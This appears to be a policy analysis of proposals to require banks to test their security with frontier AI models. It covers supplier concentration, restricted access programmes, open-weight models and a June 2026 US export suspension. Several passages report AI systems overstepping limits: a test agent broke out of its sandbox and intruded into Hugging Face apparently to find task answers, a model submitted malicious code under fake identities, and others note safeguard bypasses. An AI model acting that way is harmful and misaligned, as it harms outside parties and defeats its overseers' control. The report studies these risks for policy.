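A firm could easily test too little, because models do not find the same flaws every time. Mythos Preview completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, on a power plant, in three of ten attempts. A bank that ran a similar test only once might well find nothing.

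Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run. One run misses the flaw 70% of the time, but ten independent runs all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Security therefore depends on how much searching a firm does, as well as on which model it uses. A rule that required only quarterly testing with an approved model would treat a bank that paid for one run the same as a bank that paid for a thousand.

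Repeating a test does not help if the model can never recognise the flaw. A firm could run the test a thousand times, get a clean result each time and still be exposed. Other firms that used the same model would miss the flaw too.

### Which firms would a rule change?

A testing requirement would change the largest banks least. Those with access to frontier models already test with them, and the requirement could delay repairs if specialists had to spend their time documenting tests for supervisors. It might still stop these banks from cutting back on testing when budgets tighten, or make them test systems they have neglected. Either would improve security, but by less than starting to test would.

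A medium-sized bank with competent engineers and a working repair process could benefit much more. It may have put off testing because its board sees no urgency, or because it expects a larger bank or a software supplier to find the important flaws first. A requirement would overcome both reasons. Nobody has published a count of such banks, and without one a regulator could easily overestimate what a rule would achieve. Encouragement from supervisors, such as the ECB's request for action plans, might also persuade many of these banks to test without a binding rule.

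Firms with weak security would gain little from a frontier model and might end up worse off for having to pay for one. Installing patches, changing passwords and keys, separating networks and monitoring computers for intruders are standard measures, and according to Crisanto and colleagues they could have dealt with many of the flaws the attacker used in the Mexican breaches. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route, but typically through software that the victim had not patched. A search for unknown flaws would have done little for those victims. The cost would also weigh more heavily on small firms.

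Regulators cannot leave weak firms alone, however, because breaches at those firms harm others too. Adrian and colleagues note that AI defences need good data, well-connected systems and strong governance, and that firms differ widely in all three. A regulator could first make weak firms repair known flaws by a deadline, and could also have them run a small test on one important system. Firms told the FCA that limited trials had helped them see where repairs stalled and who was responsible for them. A similar trial would teach a weak firm something useful without producing more findings than it could handle.

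Testing also competes with other uses of AI in defence. After an intrusion in July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. A firm that expects some attacks to succeed might improve its security more by detecting intruders sooner than by searching for its remaining flaws. A testing requirement would shift money towards finding flaws whether or not that was the better use of it.

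### When the test itself does harm

The intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym tasks in a restricted environment. The agent broke out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and no changes to its public services. In a separate test by the AI Security Institute that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a real platform for sharing software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

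OpenAI had relaxed its normal safeguards for the test, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But those safeguards also limit what a bank can learn, because at launch the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused to build exploits to prove that a flaw was real. A bank that wanted such proof would need a less restricted version.

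Newer models appear to behave better. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could attack off-limits systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a similar improvement in Anthropic's controlled tests. Both results are encouraging, but they come from the labs' own simulations and do not settle how a model would behave on a bank's network.

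The danger depends on the kind of test. A model that reads source code on a machine with no outside connection can do little damage, but one that probes a live banking system could reach payment networks, suppliers and other banks. If a regulator made live tests compulsory, many more firms would run them, including some with no experience of containing such a model. These tests could cause the kind of harm to outsiders that the requirement is meant to prevent.

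After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. A bank with a legal duty to test every quarter could not safely pause its testing for the same reason near a deadline, unless the rule let its supervisor suspend the duty.

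## Who could supply the tests, and what if every firm used the same models?

If regulators made frontier-model testing compulsory at the end of 2026, most critical firms would probably turn to Anthropic or OpenAI. Other labs sell capable models, and security companies sell AI testing products, but many of those products run on the same few models. Open-weight models are the main alternative, but they trail the leaders by several months, so whether a bank could use them to comply would depend on how the regulator worded the rule.

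### Which labs have good enough models

In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, counted only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had announced models able to find and exploit unknown flaws largely on their own. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) adds that neither company had trained its models mainly for security. The models learned to break software as a result of getting better at writing it, so other labs that improve their models' coding should reach the same point.

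Anthropic, too, predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The two leading models scored about the same on short tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Crisanto and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a single skill, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Mythos Preview did better on longer attacks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security teams, completed the simulated intrusion into a company in three of ten attempts, half as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also sometimes completed the simulated attack on a power plant, while GPT-5.5-Cyber never did.

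Google is the obvious third candidate. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on ExploitGym, but that is a single result from mid-2026, and a regulator would have to test Google's current models before leaving them off a list.

Some firms would have less choice than others. According to the ESRB, most of the leading providers are based in the United States, and a few, such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are Chinese. The only prominent provider in the EU is the French company Mistral, which was not one of the two the ESRB counted.

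### How restricted access programmes work

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit who can use their strongest security models, because attackers could use the same abilities. Anthropic began by choosing its partners itself. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, of which ten were technology companies or software foundations and the other was JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

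In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare services. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours the largest institutions, and the medium-sized banks that would gain most from a testing requirement would rarely qualify.

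Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The programme then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic expected to need those capabilities.

A week later Anthropic began to sell the same model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks, and offered selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed. A restricted access programme can therefore control how much of a model's ability a customer can use, as well as who can use the model.

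OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies security specialists so that its models refuse fewer of their requests that safeguards treat as possibly harmful, such as writing an exploit. OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing than the public GPT-5.5 to do legitimate security work, but not much more capable.

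The scheme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. OpenAI's rules, as they stood on 30 November, create four levels of access:

| Level | Who can have it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Mainstream models with normal safeguards, for reviewing code, modelling threats and writing patches |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, firms and governments that OpenAI approves | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
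| Daybreak Red | Businesses that OpenAI approves | Fewer refusals on stronger models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red businesses that OpenAI approves separately | A newer specialised security model |

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that stays within the limits a researcher sets while finding and confirming exploitable flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that it first went to a small number of approved customers.

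OpenAI approves applicants at its own discretion. It asks about their security skills and planned work, and considers whether they could strengthen cyber security more widely. Under its rules, neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. If regulators required testing, a bank could be legally obliged to run a model and able to pay for it, but still depend on a private company to accept it as a suitable customer.

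A bank could not easily get round this by using another firm's access, because OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell or share it. Approved customers may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. A penetration testing company with Daybreak Red could therefore probably run the model against a bank's systems, but it could not let the bank's own staff use it.

### Who got in and who waited

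American banks got access first. Anthropic had publicly named only JPMorgan Chase, but Bank of America had been in the programme from the start, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access, though he thought it was right to limit it for now.

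By late April several US banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, while European and British banks were waiting for the company to finish its security checks, according to Reuters sources cited in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Mizuho and SMFG, were due to get access in May. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reported that they would be the first Japanese companies in the programme. Crisanto and colleagues list the New York Stock Exchange, the payment messaging network Swift and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations with access after the programme expanded in June.

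The June expansion came eight weeks after the April launch, so a bank in the first group could search its code and begin repairs before a bank in the second had run any tests. If a regulator had set both banks the same deadline, the order in which Anthropic admitted them would have helped determine which of them met it.

The ESRB expects this unevenness to last. It notes that the labs first gave access mainly to US institutions and that later expansions did not reach every EU member state. It warns that EU institutions cannot assume they will get early access to future models, because most providers answer to foreign governments. In June a US export directive cut off even some organisations that Anthropic had already given access.

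OpenAI has since tried to reach organisations with fewer resources. In September it committed $1 billion, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised access, training and technical support for providers of essential services. This could remove the main obstacle to testing for a small utility, but it would also put OpenAI's models into many more critical firms.

### Many products, few models

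A firm can buy a frontier model through a cloud provider instead of directly from a lab, so a bank can use a cloud contract it already has. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Cyber to approved customers through Amazon. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to Glasswing members through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But all four services supplied the same model, so if Anthropic changed it, customers on all four would get the new version.

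Security companies could also supply the tests. Akamai, Check Point, Cisco, Cloudflare and others build OpenAI's models into products for their own customers through its partner programme. Cisco is also a Glasswing launch partner, and Cloudflare has used Mythos Preview to search its own code. A vendor that runs models from both OpenAI and Anthropic could give a bank more varied tests than one lab would. But the vendor could also switch to a single model to save money, and the bank might not notice if the product kept the same name.

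Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

If ten security vendors each had 10% of the market for frontier-model testing, the index would be 10 × 10² = 1,000. But if five of them used lab A's model, three used lab B's and two used lab C's, the labs' shares would be 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index for models would be 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A regulator that counted only vendors would see a competitive market and miss that the index for models was more than twice the American threshold.

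A few more labs would not reduce market concentration much. A market of five equal-sized labs would still score 2,000, and six would be needed to bring the score below 1,800. These market shares are hypothetical because nobody publishes real ones for frontier-model testing.

### What surveys show about AI suppliers

The best British evidence on suppliers comes from a survey covering all kinds of AI, which the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported.

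DIGIT gives no equivalent figure for the companies that make the models. The previous survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that the top three accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. If those three were about equal in size, they would add only about 650 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

The 44% figure probably understates the concentration in frontier-model testing, because it includes suppliers of many older and simpler tools, such as models that score credit applications. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs such as OpenAI make, were only 17% of AI uses in the 2024 survey. By 2026, generative AI, which mostly runs on foundation models, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. The regulators warned against comparing the surveys closely because the firms and questions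 had changed.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed firms around the world and found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's foundation models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. Firms could name several providers, and the figures add up to 183%, so the average firm used almost two of the four. Many firms could therefore move ordinary work from one lab to another fairly quickly. But an account with a lab does not give a firm access to the lab's restricted programme, so it would help less with the most demanding security tests.

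Firms also know much less about AI they buy than about AI they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents to the October survey said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built. For the bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances. A bank might buy a second testing product for variety without learning that both products ran on the same model.

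### The shared blind spot

Suppose a test misses a particular flaw three times in ten, and ten banks all use software that contains the flaw. If their tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all run the same test, they all find the flaw or all miss it, and the chance that they all miss it is three in ten, about 50,000 times as high.

On average, three of the ten banks miss the flaw whether they use independent tests or one identical test. Independent tests usually leave a few banks exposed, while an identical test has a 70% chance of leaving none exposed and a 30% chance of leaving all ten exposed. Payments and lending can usually continue while three banks recover from an attack, but they could stop if all ten failed at once.

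Banks also gain more from sharing their findings when their tests are independent. At least one of the ten will then almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the others, so good sharing would cut the average number of exposed banks from three to almost none. If all ten run the same test and miss the flaw, they have no finding to share.

Real tests fall between these extremes. Banks using the same model would give it different instructions and search for different lengths of time, and a model can find a flaw in one run that it missed in the last. But tests with different models are not fully independent. Labs train their models on much of the same public code and published descriptions of old flaws, so all the models may miss an unusual kind of flaw.

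Even a small overlap in the flaws that models miss makes the estimate based on independence far too low. Suppose every model misses the same one flaw in a hundred, and misses the others often enough to keep the average miss rate at three in ten. All ten banks then miss that 1% of flaws, however different their suppliers are. That is about 1,700 times the six in a million that independence would give, and adding more banks or AI models to the search would not bring the rate below 1%.

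Older research on software gives good reason to doubt that errors would be independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem hard.

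Language models show a similar pattern. Elliot Kim, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure can't be carried over to security testing, because searching code is a different task from answering test questions. But larger and more accurate models, which a testing requirement would favour, made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

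Scores on security tests do not show how much two models' findings overlap. If the AISI results above are treated as the share of expert-level tasks that each model solved, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview together solved between 71% of the tasks, if their successes overlapped as much as possible, and all of them, if each solved the tasks that the other failed. If their results were independent, the combined figure would be about 91%. A regulator could measure the overlap by planting flaws in software, having several models search it, and counting the flaws that every model missed.

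A model's blind spots also matter less if criminals use the same model as banks, because a flaw it cannot recognise is hidden from both, at least until someone finds the flaw by another method. The risk is greatest when a whole sector tests with one lab's model and attackers use another's.

### Open-weight models as a check

Open-weight models are the main check on concentration, because a security company can build a testing product on one without a lab's approval. A bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the bank's copy.

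How good a check open-weight models provide depends on how far they lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published on 17 July, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then tested it on long simulated attacks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, a lag of four months. On the long attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the long-attack figure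 weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

Crisanto and colleagues cite an AISI estimate that the length of cyber task the leading models can reliably finish doubles about every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve, those four months behind the leaders can finish tasks about 55% as long, and those seven months behind can finish tasks about 36% as long. An open-weight model might therefore do well at checking a single program for familiar kinds of flaw, but much worse at finding a long route through a bank's network.

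Open-weight models were cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task and Opus 4.6 about $15. A bank with a fixed budget could run more searches with the cheaper model, which would make up for some of the difference in skill. More searches would not help find flaws that the cheaper model always misses.

Differences in how readily models refuse requests also narrow the gap for firms outside the restricted programmes. AISI met few refusals from the open-weight models, and got past those from DeepSeek V4-Pro by trying again. A bank without Daybreak Red would be choosing between GLM-5.2 and a stronger public model that may refuse to build an exploit, rather than between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. The weaker model could be more useful for confirming that a suspected flaw is real.

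The July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag appears to be the latest, but it may already be out of date. If the lag has held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview should exist by now. However, AISI cautioned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. It planned to test Kimi K3, another open-weight model, after its release at the end of July. The Bank of England wrote in November that open-weight models had continued to improve since the summer. But closed models improved over the same months, so the gap has not necessarily narrowed.

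Some banks would hesitate to use a Chinese model, and both open-weight models for which AISI published results in July were Chinese. Running the model inside the bank keeps the bank's code from reaching the developer. But the developer could still have trained the model to overlook certain flaws, and a bank would find such training very hard to detect. Even so, 15% of the industry respondents in the Cambridge survey already used DeepSeek's models for some purpose.

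Open-weight models may also add less variety than their separate origins suggest. Some developers train them partly on the answers of closed models, and this may pass on the closed models' blind spots.

### What a rule that demands "frontier" capability would do

A rule requiring firms to test with one of the most capable models available would exclude open-weight models while they lagged behind, even if it never mentioned them, because the standard would rise as the leading models improved. A security company that built its product on GLM-5.2 could not sell it to firms as a way to comply. The rule would remove the main check on concentration.

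A fixed standard would let open-weight models qualify as they caught up. A regulator could also raise the standard over time, keeping it some way behind the leading models. A rule that accepted any model as capable as the best one eight months earlier would have admitted GLM-5.2 in July on both of AISI's measures. With a six-month margin, GLM-5.2 would have passed on short tasks but failed on long attacks, so the result would have depended on the test as well as the margin.

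A margin would let firms comply with weaker tests. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will match November's GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Until then, a bank that tested only with open-weight models might miss some flaws that GPT-6 Cyber would find. Most criminals cannot get GPT-6 Cyber either, so testing with the best open-weight model would show a bank much of what those criminals could find. The remaining danger would come from attackers with better tools, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal who has bypassed the safeguards on a public model.

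A bank could reduce that danger by running an open-weight model every week and a restricted one every quarter. If the rule counted only frontier models, the weekly tests would not help it comply. Banks with tight budgets would probably drop them and lose one way to find flaws that the restricted model misses.

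## What happens if a lab or a government cuts off access?

A firm that loses access to a frontier model today loses a useful tool, but under a testing requirement it could also break the law through no fault of its own. In June 2026, a US government order suspended access to two of the most capable models for nearly three weeks, which is the best evidence so far of how a cut-off would work.

### The June 2026 suspension

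Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, which is why some accounts say that foreign users lost access and others say that everyone did. Anthropic later said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept working.

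The order also covered transfers within the United States. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for violations.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. This is the company's own account, and it had a great deal at stake in the dispute. But if the account is right, the government withdrew a model for doing roughly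 what a testing requirement would tell banks to use it for, which is finding flaws in code.

The suspension did not cover the older Claude Mythos Preview. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed they still had it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

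By Sunday, more than a hundred security and technology executives had asked the government to lift the ban, which they said had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said the halt would cut short an early period of security experiments. She warned that a ban based on nationality could split security teams that rely on foreign staff and push them towards less visible workarounds.

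American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

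Fable 5 was less useful for security work when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A bank that tested its code with the public model after 1 July could therefore have received some of its results from Opus 4.8.

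The episode shows how fast access can end and who gets it back first, but not how much damage a long interruption would do. The two models had been out for three days when access ended, so few firms can have come to rely on them, and no rule required anyone to use them. Nobody has measured whether losing them made any firm less secure.

### What banks outside the United States did

Little is public about what banks abroad did during those weeks. Many had no access to lose, because Anthropic had only begun to admit large numbers of foreign organisations on 2 June. The clearest example is an American bank, JPMorgan Chase, which had cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The article also reports that US companies with international operations were applying strict geographical rules to their use of Anthropic's models.

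The best record of what a national financial sector was doing at the time comes from Australia. In June and July its financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, held nine meetings on frontier AI with more than 380 organisations, including banks, insurers and their suppliers. Their *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) describes growing interest in using AI for defence, but little capability that firms could govern, measure and use at scale. Larger firms shared what they knew and arranged workshops for smaller ones. Participants agreed that prompt patching, access controls and tested backups mattered most. Losing access to one model would have had little effect on firms at that stage.

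While customers abroad lacked access to Anthropic's models, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. The launches gave foreign firms other options, but they don't show that the new models are as good as Anthropic's.

### The same weeks under a testing requirement

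Suppose a rule had required each critical firm to complete a test with an approved model between 1 April and 30 June, the only approved models were the ones Anthropic switched off, and those models had been available since April. If 78 banks each need 14 days and one starts each day from 1 April, the last starts on 17 June and finishes on 30 June.

By the evening of 12 June, 60 of the 78 banks have finished their tests. Another 13 have to stop partway and five cannot start, so 18 banks (23%) miss the deadline. If all 78 had been among the US institutions readmitted on 26 June, four of the interrupted banks could still have finished in time. If all 78 had left their tests until June, as firms with a quarterly deadline often would, none would have finished before the order arrived.

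The banks' regulator would then have to either waive the deadline or treat the banks as in breach. Treating them as in breach would punish them for obeying American law. A waiver would be fairer, but the regulator would have to decide within days which firms needed one and whether a test with a weaker model would be an acceptable substitute. Attackers would also learn from a public waiver that part of the sector had not finished its tests. A waiver would solve the legal problem, but the banks' code would still not have been searched for vulnerabilities.

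A bank outside the United States could also ask an American subsidiary or contractor with access to run the test. Depending on the terms of the licence, that could breach the export control, in which case the bank would be breaking one country's law to comply with another's. Even a bank in New York would have to keep foreign employees away from the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

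A rule that didn't name a specific tool would have helped, because GPT-5.5 was still on sale. But if the rule had required "the best available tools", lawyers would have had to decide whether Mythos 5 was "available" on 27 June, when more than 100 American institutions could use it and a French bank could not. If it counted as available, the French bank would have had no lawful way to comply; otherwise, the bank could have complied by using GPT-5.5.

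The interrupted tests would still be useful. If the model searched the riskiest files first, a test that stopped halfway has probably found more than half of the flaws that a full test would have found. After a repair, the bank can also rerun the exploits from finished reports, without the model, to check that the flaws are gone. For the remaining files, the bank would have to start the search again with a different model or wait for access to return.

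Nineteen days without the model would probably have made most banks only slightly less secure. Many had more flaws than they could repair, and their engineers could have spent the time on the backlog. A six-month cut-off would be far more serious, because new code would go live without the required test while attackers' models improved. The legal problem would arise at the first missed deadline, however short the interruption.

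### Other ways access can end

A firm can lose access to a model because the lab changes its product, decides to stop providing access, or goes out of business. A government order is the most dramatic cause, but not the most likely.

| How access ends | Example | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab retires the model | It replaces a model with a newer one that behaves differently. | Quite a lot. The lab can promise a minimum period of service and long notice. |
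| The price rises | Anthropic announced that on some plans Fable 5 would require usage credits after 7 July. | Fix the price for the length of the contract, but not beyond it. |
| The lab tightens its safeguards or usage policy | The new classifier in Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests. | Require notice of routine changes. No responsible lab would give up the right to react to misuse at once. |
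| The service breaks down | A data centre fails on the day a test is due. | Set targets for reliability and compensation for missing them. |
| The lab goes out of business | An administrator closes a service that loses money. | Very little. The customer would join the other creditors. |
| The lab refuses to serve the firm | OpenAI turns down an application for its restricted models. | Limit the lab's grounds for ending access once it has accepted the firm. A firm that it never accepts has no contract. |

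No contract can oblige a lab to disobey its own government. Supply contracts usually excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering, so a bank could at best negotiate for prompt notice, a refund and the return or deletion of its data. Deletion matters because Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5 to investigate misuse, so a bank could lose access while the lab still held some of the bank's source code and a list of its security flaws.

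Even where a contract covers the loss, it mostly pays the firm money. The firm would still have to test its payment system before the deadline, and the compensation for an outage would rarely come close to the cost of a serious breach.

Tighter safeguards are the hardest case for a regulator. A lab that discovers criminals misusing its model ought to tighten its safeguards within hours, and the regulator would want it to. Doing so could also stop hundreds of banks from completing a compulsory test. Restricted access programmes reduce this conflict by giving vetted firms a version with fewer safeguards, but the June order cut off that version as well.

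### Why an exit plan for cloud storage does not fit

Regulators already expect banks to plan for the loss of an important supplier, and DORA makes exit strategies compulsory for the most important technology services. In a typical plan for cloud storage, the bank keeps a copy of its data in a standard format, chooses another provider in advance, and allows several months for the move. It then rehearses the move to find out what breaks.

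A plan to switch storage providers works because the bank owns its data and many companies can store it. A bank that loses access to a frontier model can take its code and past test results to another lab, but few labs have a model that is comparably good at finding flaws. The bank also can't keep a copy of a closed model for emergencies.

An exit plan also usually assumes that the old supplier will keep providing its service during the move. In June, Anthropic's customers had a few hours. A firm that first applied to OpenAI that weekend would have had to wait, alongside other new applicants, for approval to use its more permissive models. A plan is useful only if the firm has already carried it out, by getting a second account approved and trying a second model on its own systems.

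A second American lab is not a fully independent fallback either. While Anthropic's models were offline, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request covered a new model, and OpenAI's existing models remained on sale. But a bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI to escape a government decision would still depend on the same government.

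An open-weight model avoids this problem but is several months behind the frontier. For most firms outside the United States, the realistic exit plan is therefore to accept weaker tests for a while and make up for them with closer monitoring and faster repairs. That plan is sensible, but it would break a rule that required frontier capability.

### Access as leverage

The ESRB regards the June order as a warning of something worse. It argued in July that access to frontier models could become a source of "geopolitical leverage", which a foreign government could use to coerce the EU or put direct pressure on its financial system. It also thought governments might permanently classify the models as dual-use (civilian and military) technology, which could extend controls even to academic research.

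The ESRB also described how unequal access could cause harm without an attack or a government threat. If American banks could use the best defensive tools and European banks could not, investors and customers might see European finance as less secure. Funding costs could then rise and business could move elsewhere.

The ESRB slightly overstated the disruption when it described Project Glasswing as effectively halted, since some members still had Mythos Preview. Its wider concern still holds, because an EU agency was among those that lost access while two American companies kept it.

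The ESRB pointed to a possible remedy in the EU's AI Act, which applies to any lab that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act gives the EU some power over the labs but none over the US Commerce Department. If the EU ordered a lab to keep serving European banks during an American ban, the lab would have to break one of the two laws.

Within two weeks of the June order, Therese McCarthy Hockey, a member of Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, discussed it in "Fighting fire with fire", a speech at a risk conference in Melbourne. She declined to judge the decision, but told financial firms that this "sovereign access risk" applied to any critical process, control or cyber defence that depended on a single offshore model.

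McCarthy Hockey wanted boards to treat a frontier model like any other critical dependency and to ask who controls access, what happens if the model is withdrawn and what the fallback is. APRA had reason to raise this, because its review of 11 firms the previous year had found that some relied heavily on one provider for many uses of AI. *Fight fire with fire* (Suljanovic, 2026) also summarises her broader complaint that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to manage its risks.

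She also urged firms to use AI to find and patch flaws, and warned them not to "mistake access to frontier AI models for resilience". Her advice was to use the best tool available while making sure they can manage without it. A testing requirement would make the second part much harder to follow, because a firm that had prepared its systems for the loss of a model would still have a legal duty to use one.

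### Would a requirement make governments more careful?

Supporters of a requirement can reply that any advanced technology can face export controls. Governments have restricted chips, rare earth minerals and, in the past, encryption software, and banks have kept operating. The ESRB itself considers such restrictions "not fundamentally different" from restricting frontier models. European banks also depend on American cloud providers for much more than security tests, and few people conclude that the banks should stop using them.

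The comparison is fair but incomplete, because bans on these technologies take effect at different speeds. A bank can go on using chips for years after buying them, and it keeps its copy of any encryption software it has installed, but a hosted model stops working the same day. A bank could lose access to cloud services just as quickly, but no rule requires it to use a particular cloud provider.

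A requirement might also deter governments from cutting off their allies. If an American order put every large bank in London and Frankfurt in breach of local regulations, the British and German governments would complain at once, and so would US banks with subsidiaries there. American officials would have a strong reason to exempt regulated firms or give them advance notice. The June case gives this some support, since the government retreated within three weeks under pressure from companies that wanted the models back.

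But the same case also counts against the argument. The public letter came from technology companies, many of them American, and American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. The order took effect immediately and without a detailed explanation, which does not suggest that officials had weighed the effects on foreign banks. A testing requirement abroad would discourage a careless order only if officials in Washington considered the requirement before issuing the order.

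Closer cooperation between Anthropic and the government may make another cutoff less likely. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models so that they could test the safeguards before a broad release. If officials find a problem before launch, they have less reason to recall a model that banks already use. Early access also gives them a chance to delay a model or decide who gets it first. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

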